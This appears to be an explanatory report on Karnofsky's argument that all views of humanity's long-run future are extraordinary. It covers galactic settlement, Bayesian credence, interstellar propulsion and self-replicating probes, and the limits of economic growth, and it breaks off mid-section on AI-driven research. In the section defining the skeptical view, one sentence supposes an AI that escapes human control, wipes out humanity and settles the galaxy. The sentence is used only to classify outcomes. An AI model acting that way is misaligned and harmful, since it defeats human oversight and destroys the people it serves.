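# Radical, conservative and skeptical views of humanity's long-run future, and why each looks extraordinary

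## What are the three views of humanity's long-run future?

A small literature in philosophy, economics and futures studies covers humanity's future over the next thousand, million or billion years. A central question is whether life from Earth will ever settle the rest of the galaxy, and if so, when. Some writers expect the necessary technology within a lifetime or so. Others expect it only after centuries or many millennia, and still others think settlement will never happen.

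In July 2021 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that all of these answers are extraordinary. His essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* opened a series on his blog, Cold Takes, about the hypothesis that this century is the most important in human history. He calls a claim "wild", or extraordinary, if it should make a careful person look twice. In the collected series, *The Most Important Century*, he bases his case on two observations: humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually, and no other form of life seems to have done so yet. He was arguing partly against his own earlier view, since he writes that for years he had distrusted claims about the special importance of the present simply because they sounded so grand.

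The essay's main chart is a timeline of the galaxy, drawn to scale. It starts with the beginning of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago, and the galaxy is almost without life for nearly all of the time since. The milestones of human history, from the first people to the first computers and spacecraft, are so close together that they look like a single point. Over the next 1.4 billion years or so, settlers might fill the galaxy, which could then stay populated for tens of billions of years more. Karnofsky got the 1.4 billion figure by dividing the distance to the outer edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he thinks it is probably a massive overestimate. Many of the other dates are also rough, but no plausible correction would change how the chart looks.

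A linear axis squeezes any human event into a dot, so a reader might suspect that the choice of axis makes the chart look strange. Karnofsky replies that a logarithmic axis looks no less odd, and that a linear one suits a chart meant to show how few of the years contain the turning point. That is a fair defense of the axis, but much of the chart's strangeness depends on its right-hand end, which is a forecast. The left-hand end is strange without any forecast. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if the Earth had formed one year ago, *Homo sapiens* would be less than 12 minutes old, agriculture a little over a minute old, and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds old.

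### Technological maturity

Karnofsky expects a civilization to expand once it is "technologically mature". Bostrom also uses this term, including in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for once machines did all the necessary work. A technologically mature civilization, in Bostrom's sense, has close to the greatest control over nature that anyone could ever achieve, and is limited by physics rather than by ignorance or lack of tools.

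Bostrom's reason for expecting anyone to get there, in the 2009 paper, is his Technological Completion Conjecture, the claim that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to continually pouring sand into a large box. How the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but the box eventually fills. The conjecture could fail if some capability were physically possible but too hard to develop even with endless effort, or if nobody ever happened to develop it. One can also accept the conjecture but expect the effort to stop.

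Nothing in this definition mentions space, and here Karnofsky's usage is looser than Bostrom's. A footnote to his essay treats a technologically mature civilization as the same thing as a "Kardashev Type III" civilization. That label comes from a scale of energy use that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, and which Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, quote in full. Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II captures the whole output of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Kardashev reckoned that with energy use growing at 1% a year, humanity would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of a hundred billion such stars in 5,800. (The later date cannot be literally right, because the galaxy is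 tens of thousands of light-years across and no ship could reach most of its stars in that time.)

A Type III civilization has already expanded, while a mature civilization in Bostrom's sense only has the ability to do so. Bostrom points out that having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. A civilization might master every technology that physics allows and still spend the rest of its existence around one star. Whether a civilization reaches maturity and whether it then expands are therefore separate questions to forecast.

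### The radical, conservative and skeptical views

Karnofsky calls two of the three views "conservative" and "skeptical", and the third "my view". "Radical" is this report's label for the third, used to distinguish the view from Karnofsky himself.

The radical view is that technological maturity has a good chance of arriving this century or soon after, and that expansion into space would begin then. Karnofsky thinks AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers could bring this about. Many copies of such systems could run at once, and their research would speed up further research. A productivity explosion by 2100 could then lead quickly to maturity. Spacecraft would travel to other stars, mine materials, build robots and computers, and set up settlements powered by the local sun. The inhabitants might be people or what Karnofsky calls digital people, which are minds that run on computers.

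The conservative view expects the same outcome, but later. In Karnofsky's mild version, AI turns out to have deep limits, machines that reason as well as people require a great many new scientific breakthroughs, and the whole process takes something like 500 years. That is about as long as the time since the start of the Scientific Revolution, and five to ten times as long as people have been building computers. In his extreme version, progress stagnates, today's civilizations crumble, many others rise and fall after them, and the technology arrives in 100,000 years, ten times the age of civilization. Karnofsky remarks that the difference between this and his own view is less than a pixel on his timeline. On a chart 1,500 pixels wide that ran from the start of the universe to the end of the expansion, each pixel would cover about ten million years, so a delay of 100,000 years would take up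 a hundredth of a pixel.

On the skeptical view, nothing that originates on Earth will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many routes to that outcome, including impossible engineering, lack of interest, extinction, and rivals from elsewhere who get there first or are already here in hiding. Only the result matters to the definition, so a mature civilization that stays at home counts as skeptical, however advanced its technology. So does a wave of settlement that reaches many planets but cannot hold them for billions of years. Human extinction fits the view only if it leaves no intelligent successor behind. An AI that escaped human control, wiped out humanity and then filled the galaxy would not fit, because it would have come from Earth.

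The skeptical view requires a reason why galactic settlement will never happen. Readers who distrust talk of it often say that AI is overrated, or that it will not reach human level in their grandchildren's lifetimes. That is usually a conservative opinion, since disappointment with present-day machines is not obviously a reason to think settlement will never happen. Bostrom suggests that people who doubt some radical technology will arrive should ask whether they doubt that it is ultimately feasible or only that it will arrive within a given time, such as 50, 200 or 10,000 years. Anyone who concedes that it might arrive within 10,000 years has already left the skeptical view.

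None of the three views is a judgement about what would be good, so a person can hold the radical view and dread the future it predicts, or hold the skeptical view and feel relieved. Karnofsky writes that expansion would not necessarily be a good thing, especially if it kept other forms of life from ever emerging, and that he is not advocating "excitement or glee". Part of his worry is value lock-in, in which whoever controls the expansion can keep their own values in force indefinitely. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues go further in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), describing futures in which settling space makes things worse on balance. Space is a harsher place and might favour oppressive regimes or violent conflict, and a civilization that already contained more misery than happiness would carry the misery with it.

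### What "extraordinary" can mean

Karnofsky applies "wild" to all three views, but he does not always mean the same thing by it.

Sometimes he means that a view makes our own time very unusual. Such a view is *temporally extraordinary*. If the expansion begins soon, people alive today live at the very start of the short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up, and they are among the first of an enormous number of people. The conservative view is also temporally extraordinary, since 100,000 years before the turning point is still very close to it on the timescale of the galaxy. The skeptical view can be temporally extraordinary in a different way. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky argued that if economic growth slows from here and never speeds up again, we live at the end of the fastest growth there will ever be, which lasted a couple of hundred years out of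 millions of years of human existence.

Other views are *structurally extraordinary*, meaning that they imply something strange about the world, whatever our own place in it. If aliens have already occupied the galaxy and are hiding, they must not be collecting the energy of any star we can see, at least in a way we could detect, even though they could use it for defence and other purposes. Karnofsky also finds it odd to suppose that nobody can ever copy a human mind into a computer, because brains would then have to be so special that no machine could ever reproduce what they do. The idea that we live in a computer simulation is another structurally extraordinary view.

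In the third sense, a view is extraordinary because of how much confidence it requires. Karnofsky writes that saying "no way" to galactic settlement would itself require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, people's long-run choices, the certainty of extinction, or aliens and simulations. If that confidence is a fault, a person can correct it by becoming less certain, while still thinking that settlement will probably never happen. Becoming less certain would not remove the other two kinds of strangeness. If the galaxy really is about to be settled, our time is unusual no matter how confident anyone is about it.

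Karnofsky also describes two situations he would not call wild. In one, the galaxy is already mostly populated, and history books show that we were not early. In the other, space travel, computers and the study of the brain all seem hopeless, and any other life we can detect faces the same limits. We instead observe an apparently empty galaxy and technologies that look feasible, and he finds it hard to see our position as ordinary given both. It is a separate question whether the three meanings of "wild" combine into one sound argument.

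### Credence, prior and Bayes factor

Nobody can look up which view is right, so it is useful to ask how strongly to believe each one. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The *prior* is one's credence before looking at the specific evidence. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

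Take a box of 1,000 dirty coins, one of which is gold, and draw a coin at random. The prior that it is gold is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Now pass a detector over the coin. The detector beeps for 90% of gold coins and, by mistake, for 1% of the others. It beeps. The beep is 90 times likelier if the coin is gold, so the Bayes factor is 90, and the rule for combining the numbers is

new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor = (1 / 999) × 90 = 90 / 999.

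Odds of 90 to 999 correspond to a credence of 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%. The evidence has raised the credence more than eightyfold, but the coin is still probably not gold. Because of the mistaken beeps, even a detector that never missed a gold coin would give a Bayes factor of only 100, and a credence of about 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to claims about humanity's place in history. People who call a view extraordinary usually mean that it has a low prior. A low prior is a reason to demand strong evidence, but it does not refute the view, and people disagree about how low the prior should be.

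The arithmetic also requires hypotheses that exclude one another, and the three views as Karnofsky states them do not quite do so. He thinks early expansion has a good chance, yet without contradiction he also gives the skeptical possibilities, taken together, more than half of his credence. To divide credence cleanly, we can restate the views as outcomes: expansion begins this century or soon after, expansion begins later, or expansion never happens. Exactly one of these will turn out true, so the credences must add up to 1. Anyone who lowers their credence in one outcome because it is strange must raise it in at least one of the others, which are also strange.

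### Earlier classifications

Others had sorted the possible futures before Karnofsky. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom distinguished four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Baum and colleagues distinguished four classes of trajectory for civilization: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical. The table shows where each one falls among the three views.

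| Family or class | What happens | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no successor | Skeptical |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilization falls and recovers, over and over | Skeptical if the cycle never ends in expansion; conservative if a later civilization breaks out |
| Plateau | Technology levels off at or somewhat above the present level | Skeptical |
| Posthumanity | Technology or wealth transforms the human condition | Radical or conservative, depending on the date; skeptical if the transformed civilization stays at home |
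| Status quo | Civilization goes on much as it is | Skeptical |
| Catastrophe | One or more disasters do civilization great harm | Skeptical without a full recovery; usually conservative with one |
| Technological transformation | AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology changes civilization fundamentally | Skeptical if it stays on Earth; otherwise radical or conservative |
| Astronomical | Civilization settles other worlds | Radical or conservative; skeptical if it founds only a few colonies |

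Neither scheme sorts futures mainly by date, so radical and conservative forecasts often fall in the same row. The skeptical view is spread over nearly the whole table because it includes very different futures that share an ending.

Recurrent collapse is the hardest family to place. Bostrom points out that an endless cycle needs a finely balanced cause that brings down every advanced civilization but never kills off the species. If each cycle has a fixed chance *p* of ending the pattern, through either extinction or a breakthrough, the chance that the pattern is still running after *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With *p* at 1%, it is below 1% after 500 cycles. The pattern could last forever only if *p* fell fast enough from cycle to cycle. Recurrent collapse should therefore eventually turn into one of the other families. In Karnofsky's 100,000-year version of the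 conservative view, it turns into expansion.

Similarly, catastrophes can be divided by whether the survivors rebuild. Baum and colleagues think it likely that people who lost agriculture would recover it. They are much less sure about industry, because it arose independently only once, in Britain, perhaps through luck, and the fossil fuels that were easiest to extract are already gone. In their tentative sketch, industry, once lost, is about as likely to be recovered as to be lost permanently. If that is roughly right, a forecast in which civilization collapses many times before reaching the stars involves a serious risk of permanent loss at each collapse.

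A civilization could reach technological maturity, or get part of the way there, without expanding into space. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it meets any one of several criteria, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years, so a society whose members typically lived to 600 would qualify even if it had never left the Earth. Baum and colleagues also describe technological transformations that remain on this planet. Such a civilization would presumably end at about the time the swelling Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. Some of the futures they class as astronomical also fit the skeptical view. A few small self-sufficient colonies on Mars or the moons of Jupiter might outlive the Earth, but they would add only a little to the history of civilization and would be nothing like a galaxy-scale one.

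More recently, Haqq-Misra and colleagues worked out ten scenarios for the Earth's next 1,000 years by listing combinations of political, economic, social and technological conditions and removing the inconsistent ones. Three of the resulting societies are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing. Only one grows fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion, but this is weak support for the skeptical view. The researchers wanted to give astronomers a range of examples of what technology on other planets might look like from afar, and they assign no probabilities to the scenarios, so the count doesn't imply a one-in-ten chance of expansion. They also leave out human extinction. And 1,000 years is only a hundredth of the delay that the conservative view allows, so a society that hasn't begun interstellar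 expansion by then might still do so later.

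## Could a civilization from Earth physically spread through the galaxy?

The radical and conservative views both assume that people or machines from Earth could settle other stars. If physics or engineering rules that out, the skeptical view is correct whatever happens to AI or the economy. The most distant spacecraft so far, Voyager 1, reached one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, more than 49 years after its launch (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 1,550 times as far away.

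### Travel times

Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, puts Voyager 1's speed at 17 kilometres a second. Light is about 17,600 times faster and takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy's disk. A ship at Voyager's speed would therefore need

100,000 years × 17,600 ≈ 1.8 billion years.

Karnofsky's estimate of 1.4 billion years is lower because it covers only the distance to the galaxy's outer edge. At a tenth of the speed of light, crossing the full width would take one million years. Even the slow crossing would finish before the Sun stops shining in about five billion years, and the small red stars that make up most of the galaxy will last far longer, many of them for trillions of years.

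Neither number is a forecast, because a ship as slow as Voyager 1 would not cross the galaxy in a straight line, and settlers would stop on the way. Voyager 1 will circle the galaxy's centre every 225 million years, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager Spacecraft Still Reaching for the Stars After 40 Years*. If settlers travel ten light-years at a time at a tenth of light speed, and spend 500 years at each stop building the next ships, each step takes 600 years and the 10,000 steps across the galaxy take six million. If they instead pause for 10,000 years at every stop, the total is still only about 100 million years.

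### The plan in "Eternity in Six Hours"

Karnofsky refers readers to *Eternity in six hours* (2013) for the engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the paper. They considered how to reach galaxies well beyond the Milky Way, including every one that a probe could still get to before the expansion of the universe puts it out of range. They allow technology that does not exist yet if it breaks no known law of physics. They also assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and automate any task that a person can perform. On that basis, they expect self-replicating machines and capable AI within "the next few millennia", which fits both the conservative and radical views.

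Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local rock. "Eternity in Six Hours" uses 500 tons as an upper limit on the replicator's mass, based on a design Robert Freitas published in 1980 that would need 500 years to copy itself. Its example of a smaller replicator is an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. The paper uses an estimate of 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. The acorn is weaker support for this estimate than it looks, because it needs air, water and soil, and an oak does not have to make computer chips or rocket engines.

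The energy comes from the Sun. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power goes into launching material into space, and most of the rest goes into processing it. Each new collector takes five years to make and put in place, and the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into useful energy. Every new collector speeds up the mining, so the growth is exponential. Taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

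Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, so the probes carry no fuel for speeding up. They do carry fuel for slowing down. If *v* is the speed that a probe has to lose, *u* the speed of its rocket's exhaust and *c* the speed of light, then

launch mass / final mass = exp[artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ (*u*/*c*)].

For slow ships this is close to exp(*v*/*u*). The mass rises exponentially with the speed, so the choice of rocket matters enormously:

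| Braking rocket | Cruising speed | Mass of a probe with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

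The six hours in the title come from the fusion case. Two probes for each galaxy make about 1.5 billion probes, each with 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, or 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in all. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm delivers a third of that and the launchers waste half of what they receive, leaving 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that power, supplying the probes' energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. This covers only the launches. Building the swarm takes decades, and the longest flights take billions of years.

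Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. They assume a fusion exhaust speed of 8.4% of light speed. The planned figure for Project Daedalus, a detailed British design from the 1970s that Bailer-Jones describes, was 3.3%. At that exhaust speed, according to the rocket equation, the 15-ton probe that brakes from 80% of light speed would have to weigh more than eight billion tons.

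The case for settling our own galaxy is much less fragile than the case for reaching others, because it holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. To brake from a tenth of light speed with the Daedalus exhaust, a ship needs a launch mass only 21 times its final mass. A ship carrying the 500-ton replicator from 1980 would weigh about 10,500 tons at launch. On the paper's assumptions about the swarm and the launchers, sending one such ship to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take about seven months of the Sun's output. Without a swarm, launching just one would use as much energy as humanity now consumes in 15 years, while launching a probe with a 30-gram replicator would use about as much as humanity consumes in half a minute.

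### What nobody has built yet

No existing engine or launcher comes close to these speeds. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so even a rocket that was 99% fuel would gain only about 21 kilometres a second. Reaching Proxima Centauri in 50 years would require about 25,000 kilometres a second. The Daedalus design called for igniting 250 fusion fuel pellets a second for four years. Laser fusion has so far released about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus needed, and according to Bailer-Jones, the leading facility uses one or two pellets a day.

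The main alternative is a laser that pushes a very light sail. A ten-gram sail would need about 11 gigawatt-hours of energy to reach 8.5% of light speed, and it would have to receive most of that within minutes, before the beam spread out too far. This would require a laser of around 100 gigawatts and an array of telescopes about a kilometre across. The strongest lasers that can run for long periods produce about one megawatt. The sail also could not brake, so it could photograph a planet but could not be used to settle it.

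An electromagnetic gun would need a very long barrel, a problem Armstrong and Sandberg hardly discuss. If the gun accelerated a probe at 1,000 times the Earth's gravity, its barrel would have to be longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune for the probe to reach 80% of light speed. For a tenth of light speed, the barrel would be 46 million kilometres long. Small, rugged probes could withstand more acceleration, and a laser or particle beam needs no barrel, but the launcher is at least as far from existing technology as the rocket.

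Self-replication is the most important capability still missing, because without it every settlement would depend on cargo from home. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic decades ago. One machine builds whatever a description specifies, and another copies descriptions. Given a description of themselves, the two can build a second pair and give it a copy of that description. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) points out that, in practice, a useful replicator also needs a great deal of computing power and a whole system of mining and manufacturing.

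Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a probe of less than 100 kilograms using existing and near-term technology. They estimate that it could copy 70% of its own mass, but it would have to carry the microchips for its copies. This saves money but doesn't allow exponential growth, because if every new probe needs 30% of its mass from Earth, the same cargo yields only about three times as many probes. They also thought that the AI of the time could not run large mining and manufacturing operations by itself. AI has improved a great deal since, so the chips now look like the harder problem.

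Manufacturing in space is still at an early stage. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency retrieved the fourth metal sample from a 180-kilogram printer on the International Space Station in July 2026. It predicts that orbital workshops will keep importing bearings, seals, motors and sensors until they can make them to the required standard. The space engineer Alex Ellery is more optimistic. Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue* reports that his group has extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and printed working hardware from it. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls self-replication a near-term capability and expects it to arrive before interstellar propulsion.

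*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that expansion does not require perfect replication. Machines could copy some of their parts, repair others, scavenge, and carry spares, with new probes leaving only from well-developed bases. This would work if those bases could together make every part. A large enough economy can do this, since Earth's does. Nobody knows how small a set of machines could do it, and the estimates of 30 grams and 500 tons differ by a factor of more than ten million.

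### Dust, breakdowns and copying errors

At a tenth of light speed, a gram of dust would hit a spacecraft with the energy of about 100 tons of TNT, but almost all interstellar grains are far smaller. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz stops all but the largest grains at 5 to 10% of light speed, although the journey would wear away much of the shield. The shield's mass would hardly matter to a ship of many tons, but it is a serious burden for very small probes. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) calculates that a centimetre of aluminium weighs about two grams even on a craft one centimetre wide, too much if the whole payload is meant to weigh a gram. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), however, cites earlier work that found the extra mass fairly small for well-designed probes below about 20% of light speed.

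*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates about half a millimetre of erosion on a fast trip to Proxima Centauri. If erosion grows in proportion to distance, a flight across the whole galaxy would remove about 12 metres. Travelling in short steps, with a new shield each time, would therefore be better than sending probes directly to the far side. Lower speeds would also help. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that a large probe moving close to the speed of light would barely slow down but would absorb tens of megawatts through its hull. Well below light speed, this heating rises with the cube of the speed, so halving the speed cuts it to an eighth.

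Reliability over long periods is harder to judge, because no complex machine has run unattended for even a few centuries. When Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth, it had sent no data for four days, and contact had dropped out for about 48 hours the month before, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). Its power falls by about four watts a year, and it still depends on engineers on Earth, including, as NASA JPL notes, people with experience of 1970s design.

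If a civilization spread in short steps, its ships would not need to last for millennia. At a tenth of light speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri takes about 42 years, less time than Voyager 1 has already lasted, and a ten-light-year step takes a century. Many ships could also fail without stopping the expansion. If each settlement sends out *k* ships, and each ship has a chance *q* of founding a settlement that can do the same, the number of settlements tends to grow as long as *kq* is greater than 1. Forty ships with a 3% chance each would be enough. This assumes that ships fail independently, but a design flaw that every copy inherits could stop them all.

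Crossing the galaxy in steps of ten light-years means about 10,000 generations of copying, and small errors might build up until the machines no longer work. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions and precise measurement can keep the parts within tolerance. The claim about the instructions is convincing, since computers already copy data with almost no errors. The claim about the parts is more doubtful, because each generation of tools has to make the next one accurately. Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations to keep the machines from evolving, but a strict limit would stop a slow expansion long before it crossed the galaxy.

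### Machines, digital minds and people

Carrying people would make spreading through the galaxy harder. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would technically be a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons, could not accelerate hard, and would have social problems. Nobody has yet kept people alive for long in a sealed environment that recycles everything. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, the oxygen level fell so far that the operators had to pump more in.

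Machines need raw materials and energy instead of a habitable planet. Ellery argues that most stars in the galaxy's disk have planetary bodies suitable for mining. In some earlier models, settlers pass over unsuitable worlds and leave large regions empty. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that such gaps are less likely if the settlers are machines.

A spacecraft could carry a population of digital minds, which would need no air or food and could stay switched off during the flight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond, storing a bit in each atom, could hold all the world's data and the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Once machines had built a settlement with computers and a receiver, more people could travel there as a signal at the speed of light.

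Karnofsky accepts that expansion would be harder if nobody could ever digitize a mind, but AI systems alone could still settle the galaxy, and biological people could follow more slowly. Ellery expects probes to survey the destinations of "worldships", large ships on which generations would live and die. The same technology could build habitats before the passengers arrived.

If autonomous machines also turned out to be impossible, people would have to make the journey themselves. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) describes a 1985 proposal for travelling habitats made from comets, which would take about 100,000 years to go from one star to the next. At five light-years per trip, crossing the galaxy would take around two billion years. The stars would last long enough, but each trip would require a small, closed society to survive for 100,000 years, and no human institution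 has lasted a tenth of that.

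## What supports the view that technological maturity could come this century?

Physics appears to allow a civilization from Earth to spread through the galaxy, but this doesn't show when that could happen. Most people expect the next few decades to resemble the last few, with the world economy growing by a few percent a year, so proponents of the radical view must explain why they expect much faster growth. Karnofsky begins by arguing that growth of a few percent a year is itself brief and unusual, so expecting it to continue is also a strange forecast.

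### Why growth cannot continue as it is

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the most developed economies. At that rate the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the Milky Way. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 trillion Suns, or 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which he rounds up to 10⁷⁰. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. The atom count is generous, because hydrogen is the lightest element and because much of the galaxy's mass is probably dark matter, which contains no atoms. Nobody could reach most of the galaxy in 8,200 years anyway.

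The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar calculation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He assumes the economy grows for 10,000 years, which multiplies it by 10⁸⁶, and counts only the atoms within 10,000 light-years of Earth, of which there are fewer than 10⁶⁷. That leaves 10¹⁹ present-day economies for each atom. His result is much larger than Karnofsky's mainly because 1,800 more years of growth multiply the economy by another 3 × 10¹⁵. The difference in atom counts matters far less, because Karnofsky's count is about 540 times MacAskill's, and growth of 2% a year makes up that factor in 320 years.

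Growth would reach the limits of available energy sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, Murphy calculates what would happen if humanity's energy use, now about 18 trillion watts, grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. In just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years the Sun's whole output. Whatever the energy source, waste heat alone would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Moving industry into space would avoid this heating but would not increase the Sun's output.

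Some readers of Karnofsky's essay objected that economic growth is growth in value, which does not require a proportional increase in materials. An email, for example, can replace a letter without using paper. People might keep finding more valuable uses for the same atoms, so the economy could grow while its use of materials stayed level or fell.

Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is conceivable and asks how good life would have to become. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a whole year of such seconds. He puts the total at 3 × 10⁷⁸ times today's economy, but he counts 3 × 10⁸ seconds in a year, which is ten times too many. Correcting this makes little difference, since 2% growth would reach the total in about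 9,000 years instead of 9,100. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

Murphy uses prices to argue against the same objection. If physical output stopped growing while the economy kept growing tenfold each century, food, energy and materials would fall from half of all spending to 5% in 100 years and 0.5% in 200. He thinks this is absurd, because people cannot live without these things and one rich buyer could buy up the supply. But growth could continue even if physical goods kept a fixed share of spending. Suppose people always spent a quarter of their income on physical goods whose supply was fixed, while everything else they bought improved by 2.3% a year. Real growth would still be about 1.7%. Growth would stop only if the other goods also stopped improving, so Karnofsky's question about how good anything can get is more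 useful.

He does not claim to have proved that 2% growth is impossible for 10,000 years. His point is that the only positive reason to expect it is a trend that has lasted a couple of hundred years. That seems enough to shift the burden of proof. If growth does not continue as it is, he sees three main possibilities:

- **Stagnation:** growth slows until it more or less stops.
- **Explosion:** growth speeds up until it meets some physical limit.
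- **Collapse:** a catastrophe ruins the economy, and it never again grows as fast as it does now.

An explosion would quickly use up the available room. The table assumes that energy use starts at 18 trillion watts and grows as fast as the economy.

| Growth of the economy | Doubling time | Time until energy use matches the Sun's output | Time until the economy is 10⁷⁰ times its present size |
|---|---|---|---|
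| 2% a year | 35 years | 1,550 years | 8,100 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 117 years | 610 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 44 years | 230 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 3.7 years | 19 years |

The fast cases could not actually continue as far as the last column. No ship can travel more than 230 light-years in 230 years, so an economy that doubled every year would run short of matter and energy long before it reached 10⁷⁰ times today's output.

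*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* paraphrases a common reply to this argument as "Call me in a few thousand years", and the reply is partly right. The calculation shows that the present era of growth is short compared with the past and possible future of the species. Unless civilization collapses and regrows, at most about 80 more centuries can grow as fast as this one. But the calculation doesn't imply that growth must change soon. Five hundred more years at 2% would make the economy about 20,000 times larger, which is far below any limit in the table, so the mild version of the conservative view could come true without any unusual decade. The radical view needs a separate argument that an explosion is likely this century.

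### The feedback loop between people and ideas

The argument that technological maturity could come this century starts from the fact that growth has accelerated over the long run. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history combined. Science shows a similar pattern. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which starts four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages deal with the time since 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference books favour recent events, but it would take an enormous bias to produce that imbalance.

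The usual explanation is a feedback loop between population and technology. For most of history, when people produced more food, more of their children survived. A larger population had more ideas, and any number of people could use each one. Those ideas raised output, which supported a still larger population. The economist Michael Kremer tested this account in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and found that, for most of history, larger world populations grew proportionally faster. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most populous, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

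A loop of this kind produces growth that is faster than exponential. Let *Y* be output, *Y*₀ its present level and *g*₀ the present growth rate. Ordinary exponential growth keeps the rate at *g*₀ forever. In the loop, the rate rises as output rises:

growth rate = *g*₀ × (*Y* / *Y*₀)ᵇ,

where *b* measures the strength of the feedback. The solution is

*Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *b g*₀ *t*)^(1/*b*).

With *b* equal to 1 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year, output doubles in 25 years. By then the growth rate has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. The doubling times add up to 50 years, when the formula gives infinite output. Real output can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it can still fairly describe the approach to a limit.

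The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so that extra output no longer led to extra people. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, even though output per person has risen greatly. Ideas have also become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling of transistors on computer chips had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Rich countries kept growth fairly steady by educating more people and moving more of them into research, which they cannot do forever. If nothing replaces the researchers that a faster-growing population would have supplied, models of this kind predict that growth will slowly decline.

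### How AI could restore the loop

AI that does research would let output turn into researchers again, because a company with more computers could run more copies of it. A standard equation for research shows what this would change:

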